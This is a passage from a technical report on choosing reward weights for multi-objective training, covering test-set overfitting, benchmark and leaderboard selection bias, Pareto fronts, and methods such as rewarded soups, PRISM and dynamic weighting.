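| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 20% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 26% |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. This is only partly reassuring, because averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the gain from tuning on the test set.

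The average gap in this design equals the selection bias defined earlier. The two halves are the same size and the split is random, so both rules pick equally good models on average, and any advantage on the test half is luck. Fregonara and colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar photographs. Models chosen on the validation half averaged 86.16% on CIFAR-10.1, and those chosen on the test half averaged 86.12%.

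For 30 equally good combinations with uncorrelated scores, the formula for selection bias gives a gap of about 2.7 points on MRPC and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The measured gaps are smaller because the 30 models were tested on the same examples and some were clearly better than others. If all 30 had been equally good, the two rules would have agreed only about one time in 30. On CIFAR-10 they agreed in nearly half the runs, almost always because one combination scored highest on both halves. With 100 combinations and larger sets of simplified digits, the two rules agreed in 16 of 30 runs, close to the original experiment, where the same architecture showed no gap in 17 of 30.

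The ranking of the eight architectures was the same under both rules on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbours swapped places, but the difference within each pair was not statistically significant. The best architecture was the same under both rules on every benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers who tune on test data should say so openly, and that comparisons remain useful if everyone tunes in the same way. The practice is already common. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data and reported its score on the same data.

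The preserved rankings are of limited relevance to reward weights because they compare architectures, each with its best combination of settings, whereas a developer choosing weights needs to know which setting is best. On MRPC, the best setting differed between the two halves in almost nine out of ten runs. This reduced accuracy only slightly, because the winning settings were about equally good.

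Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier results, and they expect that manual tuning or a search that does learn could produce larger gaps. In most runs they tried only 30 combinations, and they measured the effect of one search at a time, not the combined effect of many groups using the same test set for years. They used no reinforcement learning and scored every model by accuracy alone, so their experiments involved no trade-off between objectives.

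### Rewards that fail in another training setup

Booth and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a much simpler task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which the agent isn't hungry.

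The reward at each step depends on which of four states the agent is in: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, or neither. A designer therefore chooses four numbers, which act like weights on four yes/no reward components. The researchers allowed nine values for each number, from −1 to 1, and removed combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents with each reward, ranked the rewards by the agents' true success, and then repeated the experiment with a different discount factor or learning rate. With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ.

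Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. Between the rankings of rewards under different discount factors, τ was 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12, and between those under two learning rates it was 0.11. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two randomly chosen rewards are in the same order in both rankings 56% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

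The researchers also retrained agents 1,000 times with some of the rewards. The table shows two of these, which I call A and B. Reward A is −0.05, −0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 for the four states in the order above, and reward B is −0.05, −0.1, 1 and 0.5. Each figure in the table is the number of steps without hunger over all of training, taken from the middle of the reported range.

| Training setup | Reward A | Reward B |
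|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, learning rate 0.05 | 98,100 | 99,100 |
| γ = 0.8, learning rate 0.05 | 107,300 | 81,600 |
| γ = 0.5, learning rate 0.05 | 100,700 | 9,900 |
| γ = 0.99, learning rate 0.25 | 53,800 | 61,600 |

The two rewards perform almost equally well in the first setup, so further testing there would not reveal that B nearly stops working at γ = 0.5. This is probably because B penalizes an agent slightly more for being only hungry than for being both hungry and thirsty, so drinking lowers the agent's reward until it reaches the food. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for only 3% of its value, which is too little to make up for that loss.

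Reward A did well at all three discount factors, so a low correlation between rankings does not mean every reward is fragile. At γ = 0.8, A beat the reward that had ranked first at that discount factor in the original search, by 107,300 to 87,700. The original winner had probably been lucky, since the search compared 5,196 candidates with ten agents for each. Such noise also lowers the correlations, so part of the disagreement between rankings may come from the small number of agents. The measure of success also adds up performance over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final result raise it. A developer who cares only about the finished model might see less disagreement.

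Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards. Of the six pairs of algorithms, PPO and A2C, which are related, had the highest τ, at 0.25. The other five values lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and with so few rewards, none differed clearly from zero.

The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, and they tried about four different rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted a reward that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the researchers' test. The test was strict, because participants failed if an earlier reward of theirs clearly beat the one they submitted with even one of three standard algorithms. When Booth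 and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

Of all 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward under which even a perfect learner would not have done the intended task in every layout. Most participants had ranked the four states from worst to best and given them numbers to match. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. The ranking was sensible, but the participant had not considered how reward adds up over time. This failure is more basic than overfitting because changing the algorithm would not fix such a reward.

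The researchers' separate survey on trial and error suggests why such mistakes persist. Of its 24 respondents, 18 had judged their latest reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 had plotted a measure of performance. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning stalled, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. None of these checks tests whether the reward would work in a setup other than the current one.

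### Why the two results are compatible

| | Fregonara and colleagues | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they chose | Hyperparameters | The four numbers in a reward |
| What they then changed | The examples used for scoring | The discount factor, learning rate or algorithm |
| What they kept the same | The trained models | The task and the measure of success |
| What they ranked | Architectures | Rewards |

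Fregonara and colleagues compared two rules for choosing from the same 30 models and checked the chosen models without retraining them, so their experiment isolates the effect of chance in which examples were sampled. Booth and colleagues kept the same measure of success but trained new agents under different conditions. A weight setting can hold up on a new sample of examples and still fail when new agents are trained with it under different conditions.

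In *OASES*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared weights for one reward component at two sizes of language model. They trained the models to answer questions by searching for evidence over several turns. The final answer earned a reward for its accuracy, and each search earned the improvement it made to an interim answer, multiplied by the weight α. On one benchmark of questions that require several facts, the 7-billion-parameter model did best at α = 0.6 and the 14-billion-parameter model at α = 0.2. Every positive value they tried beat zero at both sizes.

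The difference between the best weights for the two model sizes may be partly noise. The paper gives the seven-billion-parameter model's score on this benchmark as 58.1 in its main results and 59.7 in a later comparison. This 1.6-point gap is larger than the 1.05 points the model lost when the researchers removed the search reward. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using some search reward on this benchmark than for using a particular weight for each model size.

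### Evidence from public benchmarks

Researchers have also tested for overfitting by building new versions of old benchmarks. In the best-known examples, reviewed by Fregonara and colleagues, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using the original methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. Models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. A study of more than 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions likewise found little sign of severe overfitting from repeated use of a test set.

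Results for language models are more mixed. *VeRA* (2026) generated new versions of existing questions and tested 16 models on them. Average accuracy changed by +0.35 and −1.04 points on two of the test sets, but it fell by 14.2 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where every model did worse. That was about twice the fall for a more recent year of the competition, which suggests that the models were familiar with the published problems, probably from their training data. Choosing among a few settings could hardly produce a fall of that size in all 16 models.

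*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions. Scores changed, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Rewording tests whether a model depends on the exact phrasing, but it keeps the underlying questions, so scores can still be affected by which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

Rankings are much less secure where many models have almost the same score. Xu and colleagues applied their correction for selection to 14 language-model benchmarks and estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, a score that was an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.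 The researchers tested their method by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half, and found that the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

This doesn't contradict the stable rankings that Fregonara and colleagues found. Their architectures' scores were mostly far enough apart that a small rise in all of them didn't change the order. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, 13 entries had scores too close to rank reliably. Different reward weights for one model can produce scores that are far apart or close together, depending on how much the weights change its answers.

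Testing several versions and publishing only the best score also inflates results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could do this privately on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

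*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports submitting the same model to LMArena twice under different names. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but picking the highest-rated of several versions turns such noise into an inflated rating. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would be overrated by about 20 points on average.

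Real versions also differ in quality, so private testing can lead to a better model as well as a luckier score. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but the size of the effect is unclear because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. According to The Decoder, LMArena defended the practice by saying that it helps developers find the version people prefer. This is a good reason to allow private testing, but it does not justify reporting the winning version's first score as unbiased.

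The leaderboard's policy, which Arena last updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm that the model they tested before release is the one they will release. This stops a developer from publishing the score of one version and releasing another. If a developer tests many versions and picks the one with the highest score, the requirement does not by itself remove the luck in that score.

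### Is tuning reward weights on the test set harmless?

The case that test tuning does little harm rests on several premises, which the findings of Fregonara and colleagues make plausible for ordinary hyperparameters:

1. The developer tries few settings and does not use test results to decide what to try next.
2. The test set is large enough for luck to change scores only slightly.
3. One setting is usually best on any sample of questions, so selection data and test data lead to the same choice.
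4. Everyone in a comparison tunes in the same way, so all the scores rise by similar amounts.
5. Readers care about which model is best, not about its exact score.
6. The chosen setting will be used with the same model and training method.

None of the experiments above measured the effect of using the test set to choose a language model's reward weights, so applying their findings to reward weights is an inference.

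Developers often try only a few settings, because each one requires a training run. Chen and colleagues tried five in the factuality study. But developers who search the weights inside a reward model, or have a language model revise the reward, can try far more, and they often use each result to choose the next attempt.

The second premise is weaker because the benchmarks in the factuality study are closer in size to RTE and MRPC than to CIFAR-10. Luck could account for much of a small gain in win rate on any one of them.

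The third premise probably fails most often. A bad learning rate can ruin training, so a few hyperparameter settings may stand out on any sample. But reward weights often trade one quality for another, so several settings can be equally good overall. If five settings tie exactly, selection data and test data will agree on the winner only about one time in five. Selection bias affects the reported score most when settings tie like this, even though the choice then makes no difference to overall quality. The choice may still matter a lot to users, because two settings with the same average of precision and win rate can produce a careful, terse model and a chatty, less accurate one.

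Whether one setting stands out also depends on the score. In the factuality study, the three settings with μ = 0.1 had such similar precision that chance could have determined their order, but their win rates differed enough that a developer would be unlikely to mistake the worst for the best.

The fourth premise fails whenever a researcher compares a tuned model with one that had nothing to tune. The factuality study compares its trained model with the base model, which has no reward weights, so selection can raise only the trained model's score. The same happens when a researcher tunes the weights for a new algorithm and keeps the published weights for an old one. This can change which model appears to win. On MRPC, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data, and by 87.2% to 87.1% when both were tuned on test data. If only RoBERTa had been tuned on test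 data, it would have appeared to win by 87.1% to 86.2%.

Exact scores also matter more for choosing reward weights than the fifth premise implies. Even if a two-point bias changes no ranking, it can move a win rate from below 50% to above it and so hide a loss of helpfulness.

On the sixth premise, the grid-world experiments and, more weakly, the search experiment suggest that a weight that works well for one model or algorithm may not suit another. This matters only if someone reuses the weight. The intended use can also differ from the benchmark. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had ten hours to train a small model for a single benchmark. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B base model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's general-purpose version. The improvement may be entirely real for that kind of task, but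 it is no reason to prefer the specialized model for general use.

Blum and Hardt proposed that when many developers reuse a benchmark for years, they mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far. Most submissions then reveal little about the test set, so overfitting stays small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can weaken when a benchmark measures several qualities.

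Suppose three models are submitted in turn. On two tasks, the first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. If both tasks count equally, the second model sets a record with an average of 40%, and the third, at 50%, does not. If a developer may also count only the second task, the third model sets a record too. With more tasks and more possible weightings, many more submissions can set a record under at least one weighting, and each one that does reveals something about the test set.

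Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size grows with √k in the worst case, so 100 times as many submissions require a test set ten times as large.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with artificial submissions that sent each question to one of two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw only a submission's overall score, and only when it set a new record. In the other, it saw the submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them. The attacker's final entry came first on the reused test but not on held-out questions in 49% of trials with the overall score alone, and in 95% with the task scores.

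The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than the number of models anyone would train with reinforcement learning to choose a few weights. A search over a reward model's stored attribute scores can easily try that many weightings, but it would not normally be designed to exploit the test set. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development overfits to the test set.

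## Pareto fronts in place of a single weighting

A developer who doesn't want to fix the weights in advance can train several models with different weights, discard the dominated ones, and choose among the rest. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of available models that no other available model dominates. Adding a new model can change the front, so it shows the best trade-offs achieved so far, which may not be the best possible.

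### What dominance can settle

In the factuality study, Chen and colleagues also trained two models without online reinforcement learning. One learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. It reached 55.9% precision, 17.5 correct claims and a 51.0% win rate. Further training on pairs of more and less precise answers produced a model with 67.8% precision, 25.7 correct claims and a 37.8% win rate. The main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) beats both, and the base model, on all three scores. A developer who cares only about these scores can discard the other three models without deciding how much each score matters.

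None of the five weight settings dominates another, so the data alone are not enough to choose one. The setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 has the highest precision, the one with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 has the most correct claims, and the main model has the highest win rate. The precision-only setting has a higher win rate than the most precise setting and higher precision than the other three. The setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 has more correct claims than the main model or the precision-only setting, and a higher win rate than the other two.

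The result depends on which scores the developer counts. On precision and win rate alone, the main model dominates both settings that reward detail and helpfulness together, and only three settings remain. Each added objective gives a model another chance to be best at something, so dominance rules out fewer models. Leaving an objective out risks ruling out a model that is better on a quality nobody measured.

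### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose a developer wants answers that are correct and short, and has three policies. The thorough policy always gives long, correct answers, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. The terse policy always gives short, wrong answers, so it scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. The compromise policy gives short, correct answers 40% of the time and long, wrong answers the rest of the time, so it scores 0.4 on both.

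No policy dominates the compromise, since each of the others scores 0 on one objective. But no weighted sum selects it. If accuracy has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the totals are

thorough: w  terse: 1 − w  compromise: 0.4

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never ranks first. If it scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would rank first for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

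Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the problem geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. On a graph with one objective on each axis, each choice of weights sets the slope of a straight line. Moving this line inward from the top right until it touches a point finds the policy with the highest weighted sum. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it never reaches a point in a hollow between two others. A front with such a hollow is non-convex, and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this limit of fixed weights well known.

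Other forms of scalarization can select points in the hollow. Maximizing the product of the two scores selects the compromise, because its product is 0.16 and the others' is 0. Tchebycheff scalarization minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With equal weights and an ideal score of 1 on each objective, it also selects the compromise, whose largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others.

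A developer can answer this objection by flipping a coin for each question and using the thorough policy for heads and the terse one for tails. The average scores are 0.5 and 0.5, which dominate the compromise. If only average scores matter, the weighted sum has missed nothing useful. A language model already samples its words partly at random, so a single model could in principle learn to behave like this mixture. The geometric argument is therefore weaker for language models than it appears, although in practice training may not find every such mixture.

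The same reasoning applies to the factuality study. Sending half the questions to the most precise model and half to the main model would give averages of 71.3% precision, 33.7 correct claims and a 45.7% win rate, better than the precision-only setting on all three. Sending 73% of questions to the main model and 27% to the model with the most correct claims would slightly beat λ = 0.01 with μ = 0.1. So no weighted sum of the three benchmark scores would ever pick either of the beaten settings, even though Chen and colleagues consider the one with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 a reasonable choice. Its margin of defeat is only 0.3 points of win rate and 0.3 correct claims, which noise could easily reverse. (Training with a weighted sum did produce both models, because the reward components differ from the benchmark scores.)

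An average is acceptable when only the total matters, as with computing costs, but not when one answer needs both qualities. The coin flip never produces an answer that is both correct and short, while the compromise policy does 40% of the time. An excellent answer to one patient also doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another. Random mixing can also give two people who ask the same question very different answers.

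If the developer needs both qualities in the same answer, changing the reward may work better than abandoning the weighted sum. Suppose brevity counts only when the answer is correct, as in the conditioned rewards described earlier, and has twice the weight of accuracy. The thorough policy then earns 1, the terse policy 0, and the compromise 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The compromise now has the highest weighted sum because the components measure what the developer wants.

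### Ways to produce a range of trade-offs

The most direct method is to train one model for each weight setting, score all of them on selection data, and discard the dominated ones. Its main disadvantage is the amount of compute it needs. With weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, there are 66 settings for three objectives and 1,001 for five. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a training run took about 14 hours on eight high-end GPUs, so 66 runs in succession would take more than five weeks.

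Evenly spaced weights also don't produce evenly spaced models. In the mathematics experiment with GDPO, several length weights gave nearly the same model. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weight so that the solutions spread evenly along the front. An older method, Optimistic Linear Support, uses the results so far to decide which weights to try next.

**Averaging parameters.** Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs only one training run per reward. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, describe its steps:

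1. Make a copy of the same starting model for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward alone.
3. Average the copies' parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with shares λ that sum to 1.

The developer can change the shares afterwards without further training. But averaging parameters is not the same as averaging behaviour. Suppose a model multiplies its two parameters. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Training the specialized models from the same starting model makes such mismatches less likely, but Ghari and colleagues warn that if the specialized models drift far apart, the merged model may do badly on every objective.

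They therefore merge the copies every m steps and continue training each one from the merged model. If m equals the whole training run, this is rewarded soups. If m is 1, it is ordinary training on a weighted sum, since averaging one small step for each reward is equivalent to taking one step on the weighted average of the rewards. Their theory suggests that an intermediate m may work best, but it assumes convex losses, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

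**Taking the weights as input.** A developer can also train one model to follow any weight setting. Each training prompt includes a set of weights, such as 0.7 for precision and 0.3 for detail, and the reward for the answer uses those weights. After training, whoever runs the model sets the weights in the prompt. Ghari and colleagues describe a variant in which developers attach each example answer's reward scores to its prompt and train the model to imitate the answers, so that it learns which answers go with which scores. Lu and colleagues object that such methods still use weighted sums and so miss the same hollows in the front. The model also has to learn many trade-offs, which may be harder than learning one.

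**Combining policies.** Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate policy for each reward and combine them as the model writes. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy to produce answers that fail on at least one reward, so that the combined model can avoid them. All the policies share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix that follows the prompt. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. PRISM combines the logits z from its policies:

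z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

Here z₋ comes from the negative policy, and the α's minus γ sum to 1. Suppose the model must choose between a tool that buys cinema tickets and one that looks up show times. The correctness policy's logit is 2 higher for buying, the format and length policies' logits are each 1 lower, and the negative policy's logits are equal. With weights of 0.55 on correctness and 0.25 each on format and length, the combined logit is 0.6 higher for buying, which gives it a 65% probability. Swapping the weights of correctness and format lowers that to 43%. These logits are invented, but in the paper's own example the model also bought the tickets when correctness had the most weight and looked up show times when format did.

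On two science benchmarks, PRISM had the highest overall score for all three base models. Its lead was largest with the weakest base model, at 17.8 points, but most of that came from better formatting. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, that model followed the required format in 81.3% of answers with PRISM and 27.7% with the best rival, while its accuracy was 33.0% and 30.8%. With another base model, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points, but its separate scores average 65.9, not the printed 71.3, which reduces the lead to 2.6. On a benchmark of software tool use, PRISM scored higher than GDPO on format and on one measure of accuracy but slightly lower on a stricter measure (36.2% against 36.4%), so neither method dominates the other.

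Liang and colleagues do not state the weights of the summed-reward baseline, and they report only one version of it for each base model. Their results therefore don't show that PRISM beats well-chosen fixed weights. PRISM's clearer advantage is that developers can adjust the trade-off after training, though they still set the α's by hand. With three rewards, responses took 2.12 seconds instead of 2.01, but running four branches for every token requires more computation.

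Parameter averaging, weight-conditioned models and PRISM all make it easy to try hundreds of trade-offs on a benchmark. As with weights inside a reward model, trying more of them makes it more likely that the one chosen scored well by chance.

### Hypervolume and dynamic reward weighting

Comparing two fronts requires a score for a whole set of models. The usual one is hypervolume, the size of the region that lies below at least one model in the set and above a chosen reference point. This is an area with two objectives and a volume with three.

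The choice of reference point can change which set of policies has the larger hypervolume. With a reference point of (0, 0), the thorough and terse policies together have a hypervolume of 0, because each covers a strip with no width. The compromise alone has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With a reference point of (−1, −1), the thorough and terse policies each cover an area of 2 and overlap in an area of 1, for a total of 3, while the compromise covers 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. A reference point far below the scores gives more credit to extreme models.

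Lu and colleagues use hypervolume in one of their two methods for adjusting rewards during training. In this hypervolume-guided form, the developer chooses fixed weights, and each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted sum of rewards for each sampled answer.
2. Multiply it by a factor that depends on the latest progress, and update the model.
3. Score the updated model on validation data, and calculate how much it would add to the hypervolume of the best models so far.
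4. Set the next factor to 0.5 + 1.5·tanh(added hypervolume), and add the model to the front if the increase is positive.

A step that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5, and one that adds 0.2 gives a factor of about 0.8. The same factor applies to all the weights, so the ratio between them never changes. Standard GRPO cancels a common factor, as explained earlier, so this method should make almost no difference unless the researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

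The researchers trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They tried three weight settings with each of three training algorithms, and averaged the scores of the models on each resulting front. The hypervolume-guided method had better averages than fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and mixed results in the other five. Results with the REINFORCE algorithm varied so much between runs that the researchers trained each of its configurations three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

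Their gradient-based form doesn't use the developer's preferences. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most improve an objective. The method starts with equal weights and calculates each objective's influence at every step:

influence of objective i = gradient of i · (sum of all the gradients)

It multiplies each weight by exp(η × influence/μ), where η and μ control the size of the change, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others. For example, with influences of 2, 1 and 0 and η/μ = 0.1, three equal weights become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. In the mathematics experiment, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

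The table gives average scores under GRPO. The bottom row comes from the researchers' hypervolume experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule and a tighter limit on update size.

| Weighting | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| Fixed, more weight on accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
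| Fixed, more weight on brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| The same weights in the hypervolume experiment | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |

The gradient-based method gave much shorter answers than the fixed weights in its own experiment, with no loss of accuracy. But fixed weights did almost exactly as well in the hypervolume experiment. Changing the training settings shortened answers with these weights by 192 tokens, about as much as the gradient-based method did. The method also reached its front in 6.1 fewer steps on average, but its runs took about 24 hours, compared with 14 in the hypervolume experiment.

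### The case for fixed weights

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks, have had a similar argument. Many proposed algorithms that balance the tasks during training and reported better results than with fixed weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the improvement was real.

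A model that minimizes a weighted sum of losses with fixed positive weights is always on the Pareto front. If the losses are also convex, each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights, so no other algorithm can do better than fixed weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so Xin and colleagues turned to experiments.

Researchers trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They also trained models with five more elaborate algorithms, all of which produced results on the same Pareto front as the fixed shares. In most runs, the weights that the algorithms assigned barely changed during training, so the algorithms behaved much like fixed weights. With French and Romanian, shares close to 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on both languages, while the elaborate methods stayed near equal weights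 and did much worse on new text.

The elaborate methods also train more slowly. Calculating a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A larger model with fixed weights slowed training by a similar amount but improved results in both languages.

Xin and colleagues attribute many of the earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only a few widely spaced learning rates. In one test by Xin and colleagues, the choice of three rates to try caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as the random seed did. A new method can therefore seem better in every repeated run because its learning rate happened to suit it.

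Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler method, a plain sum of the losses. Combined with standard techniques for stabilizing training, it matched or beat complex algorithms in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. However, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that searching for good weights takes more compute with every added task, and Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, regard finding them without an exhaustive search as an open problem.

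These results may not carry over fully to language models trained on several rewards. In translation, each example belongs to one task and the training text is fixed. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own answers, and all the rewards apply to each answer. An easy reward such as brevity can therefore change the answers the model uses to learn everything else.

Lu, who also led the work on dynamic weighting, and Jiang provide a more direct test. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model three times with equal fixed weights and three times with the gradient-based method. Average accuracy was 35.9% with fixed weights and 36.1% with the gradient-based method, answers averaged 113 and 112 tokens, and clarity was above 99% in both cases. Both accuracies were more than 17 points below the 53.5% reached by training on accuracy alone. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, accuracy fell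 20 points from its peak under equal fixed weights, and no other method had a comparable fall. That comparison used single runs, and because the fixed weights were untuned, it is evidence against equal weights but not against well-chosen ones.

They also tested PAMA, an algorithm introduced in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025). He and Maghsudi, who developed it, report that it consistently beat their baselines. Lu and Jiang found that it failed to learn, and in the earlier study by Lu and colleagues it reached about 36% accuracy, compared with 83% for fixed weights. Lu and colleagues had to reimplement PAMA because its code was not public, so they may have introduced an error. Even so, a developer should compare any new method with several well-tuned fixed weight settings on their own task before accepting its added complexity.

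### Fronts can overfit too

A model can be on the front by luck. If five weight settings differ only by independent noise in their scores on three objectives, an average of 3.3 of them will look undominated. With 30 settings, the average is 8.8. Being on a front is therefore weak evidence of quality when the scores are close together. The settings in the factuality study, however, differ too much in win rate and correct claims for noise to explain their whole front.

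*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) studies how a Pareto front changes on new data. Models that are undominated on validation data may be dominated on test data. They may also stay undominated but change places on the front, so that the model a developer chose for its precision has the best recall instead.

Scoring the models on test data and drawing a new front from those scores hides overfitting to the validation data. The new front leaves out models that did badly on the test, although a developer relying on validation scores might have chosen one of them. It also favours methods that return many models, since some are likely to score well on the test by luck.

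Feurer and colleagues instead keep every model from the validation front and calculate two fronts on the test data. The optimistic front contains the models that no other model dominates. The pessimistic front contains the models that do not dominate any other, which are the worst choices a developer might make. The approximation gap is the difference between the hypervolumes of the two fronts.

For example, suppose models A, B and C are all on the validation front, and their test scores are (0.85, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.65, 0.8). On the test data, C dominates B. The optimistic front is A and C, with a hypervolume of 0.62 above (0, 0). The pessimistic front is A and B, with a hypervolume of 0.485, so the gap is 0.135. If no model dominated another on the test data, the two fronts would be the same and the gap would be zero.

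The researchers tried this on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with precision and recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds) as the objectives. They tuned a random forest classifier by trying random settings.

| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic, test | Pessimistic, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
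| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

Going from 200 to 500 settings improved the validation front but made the pessimistic test front worse. A developer who chose badly from the larger search could therefore end up with a worse model than from the smaller one. With a linear classifier, even the optimistic hypervolume fell, from 0.599 to 0.592. Feurer and colleagues chose this dataset because it is small and gives variable results, so the effect would probably be weaker with more data. They did not test language models, but their protocol needs only each model's scores on two sets of questions, so developers could apply it to weight settings without retraining. Pareto Testing, which a later section describes, goes further by checking candidates from a front with statistical tests.

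### Someone still has to choose

A front shows which trade-offs are available, but a developer can usually release only one default model. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of three balancing algorithms changed with the weight they gave each language. One algorithm came first when French had 90% of the weight, but last when the languages were weighted equally. Picking a point on a front requires a similar judgement about how much each objective matters.

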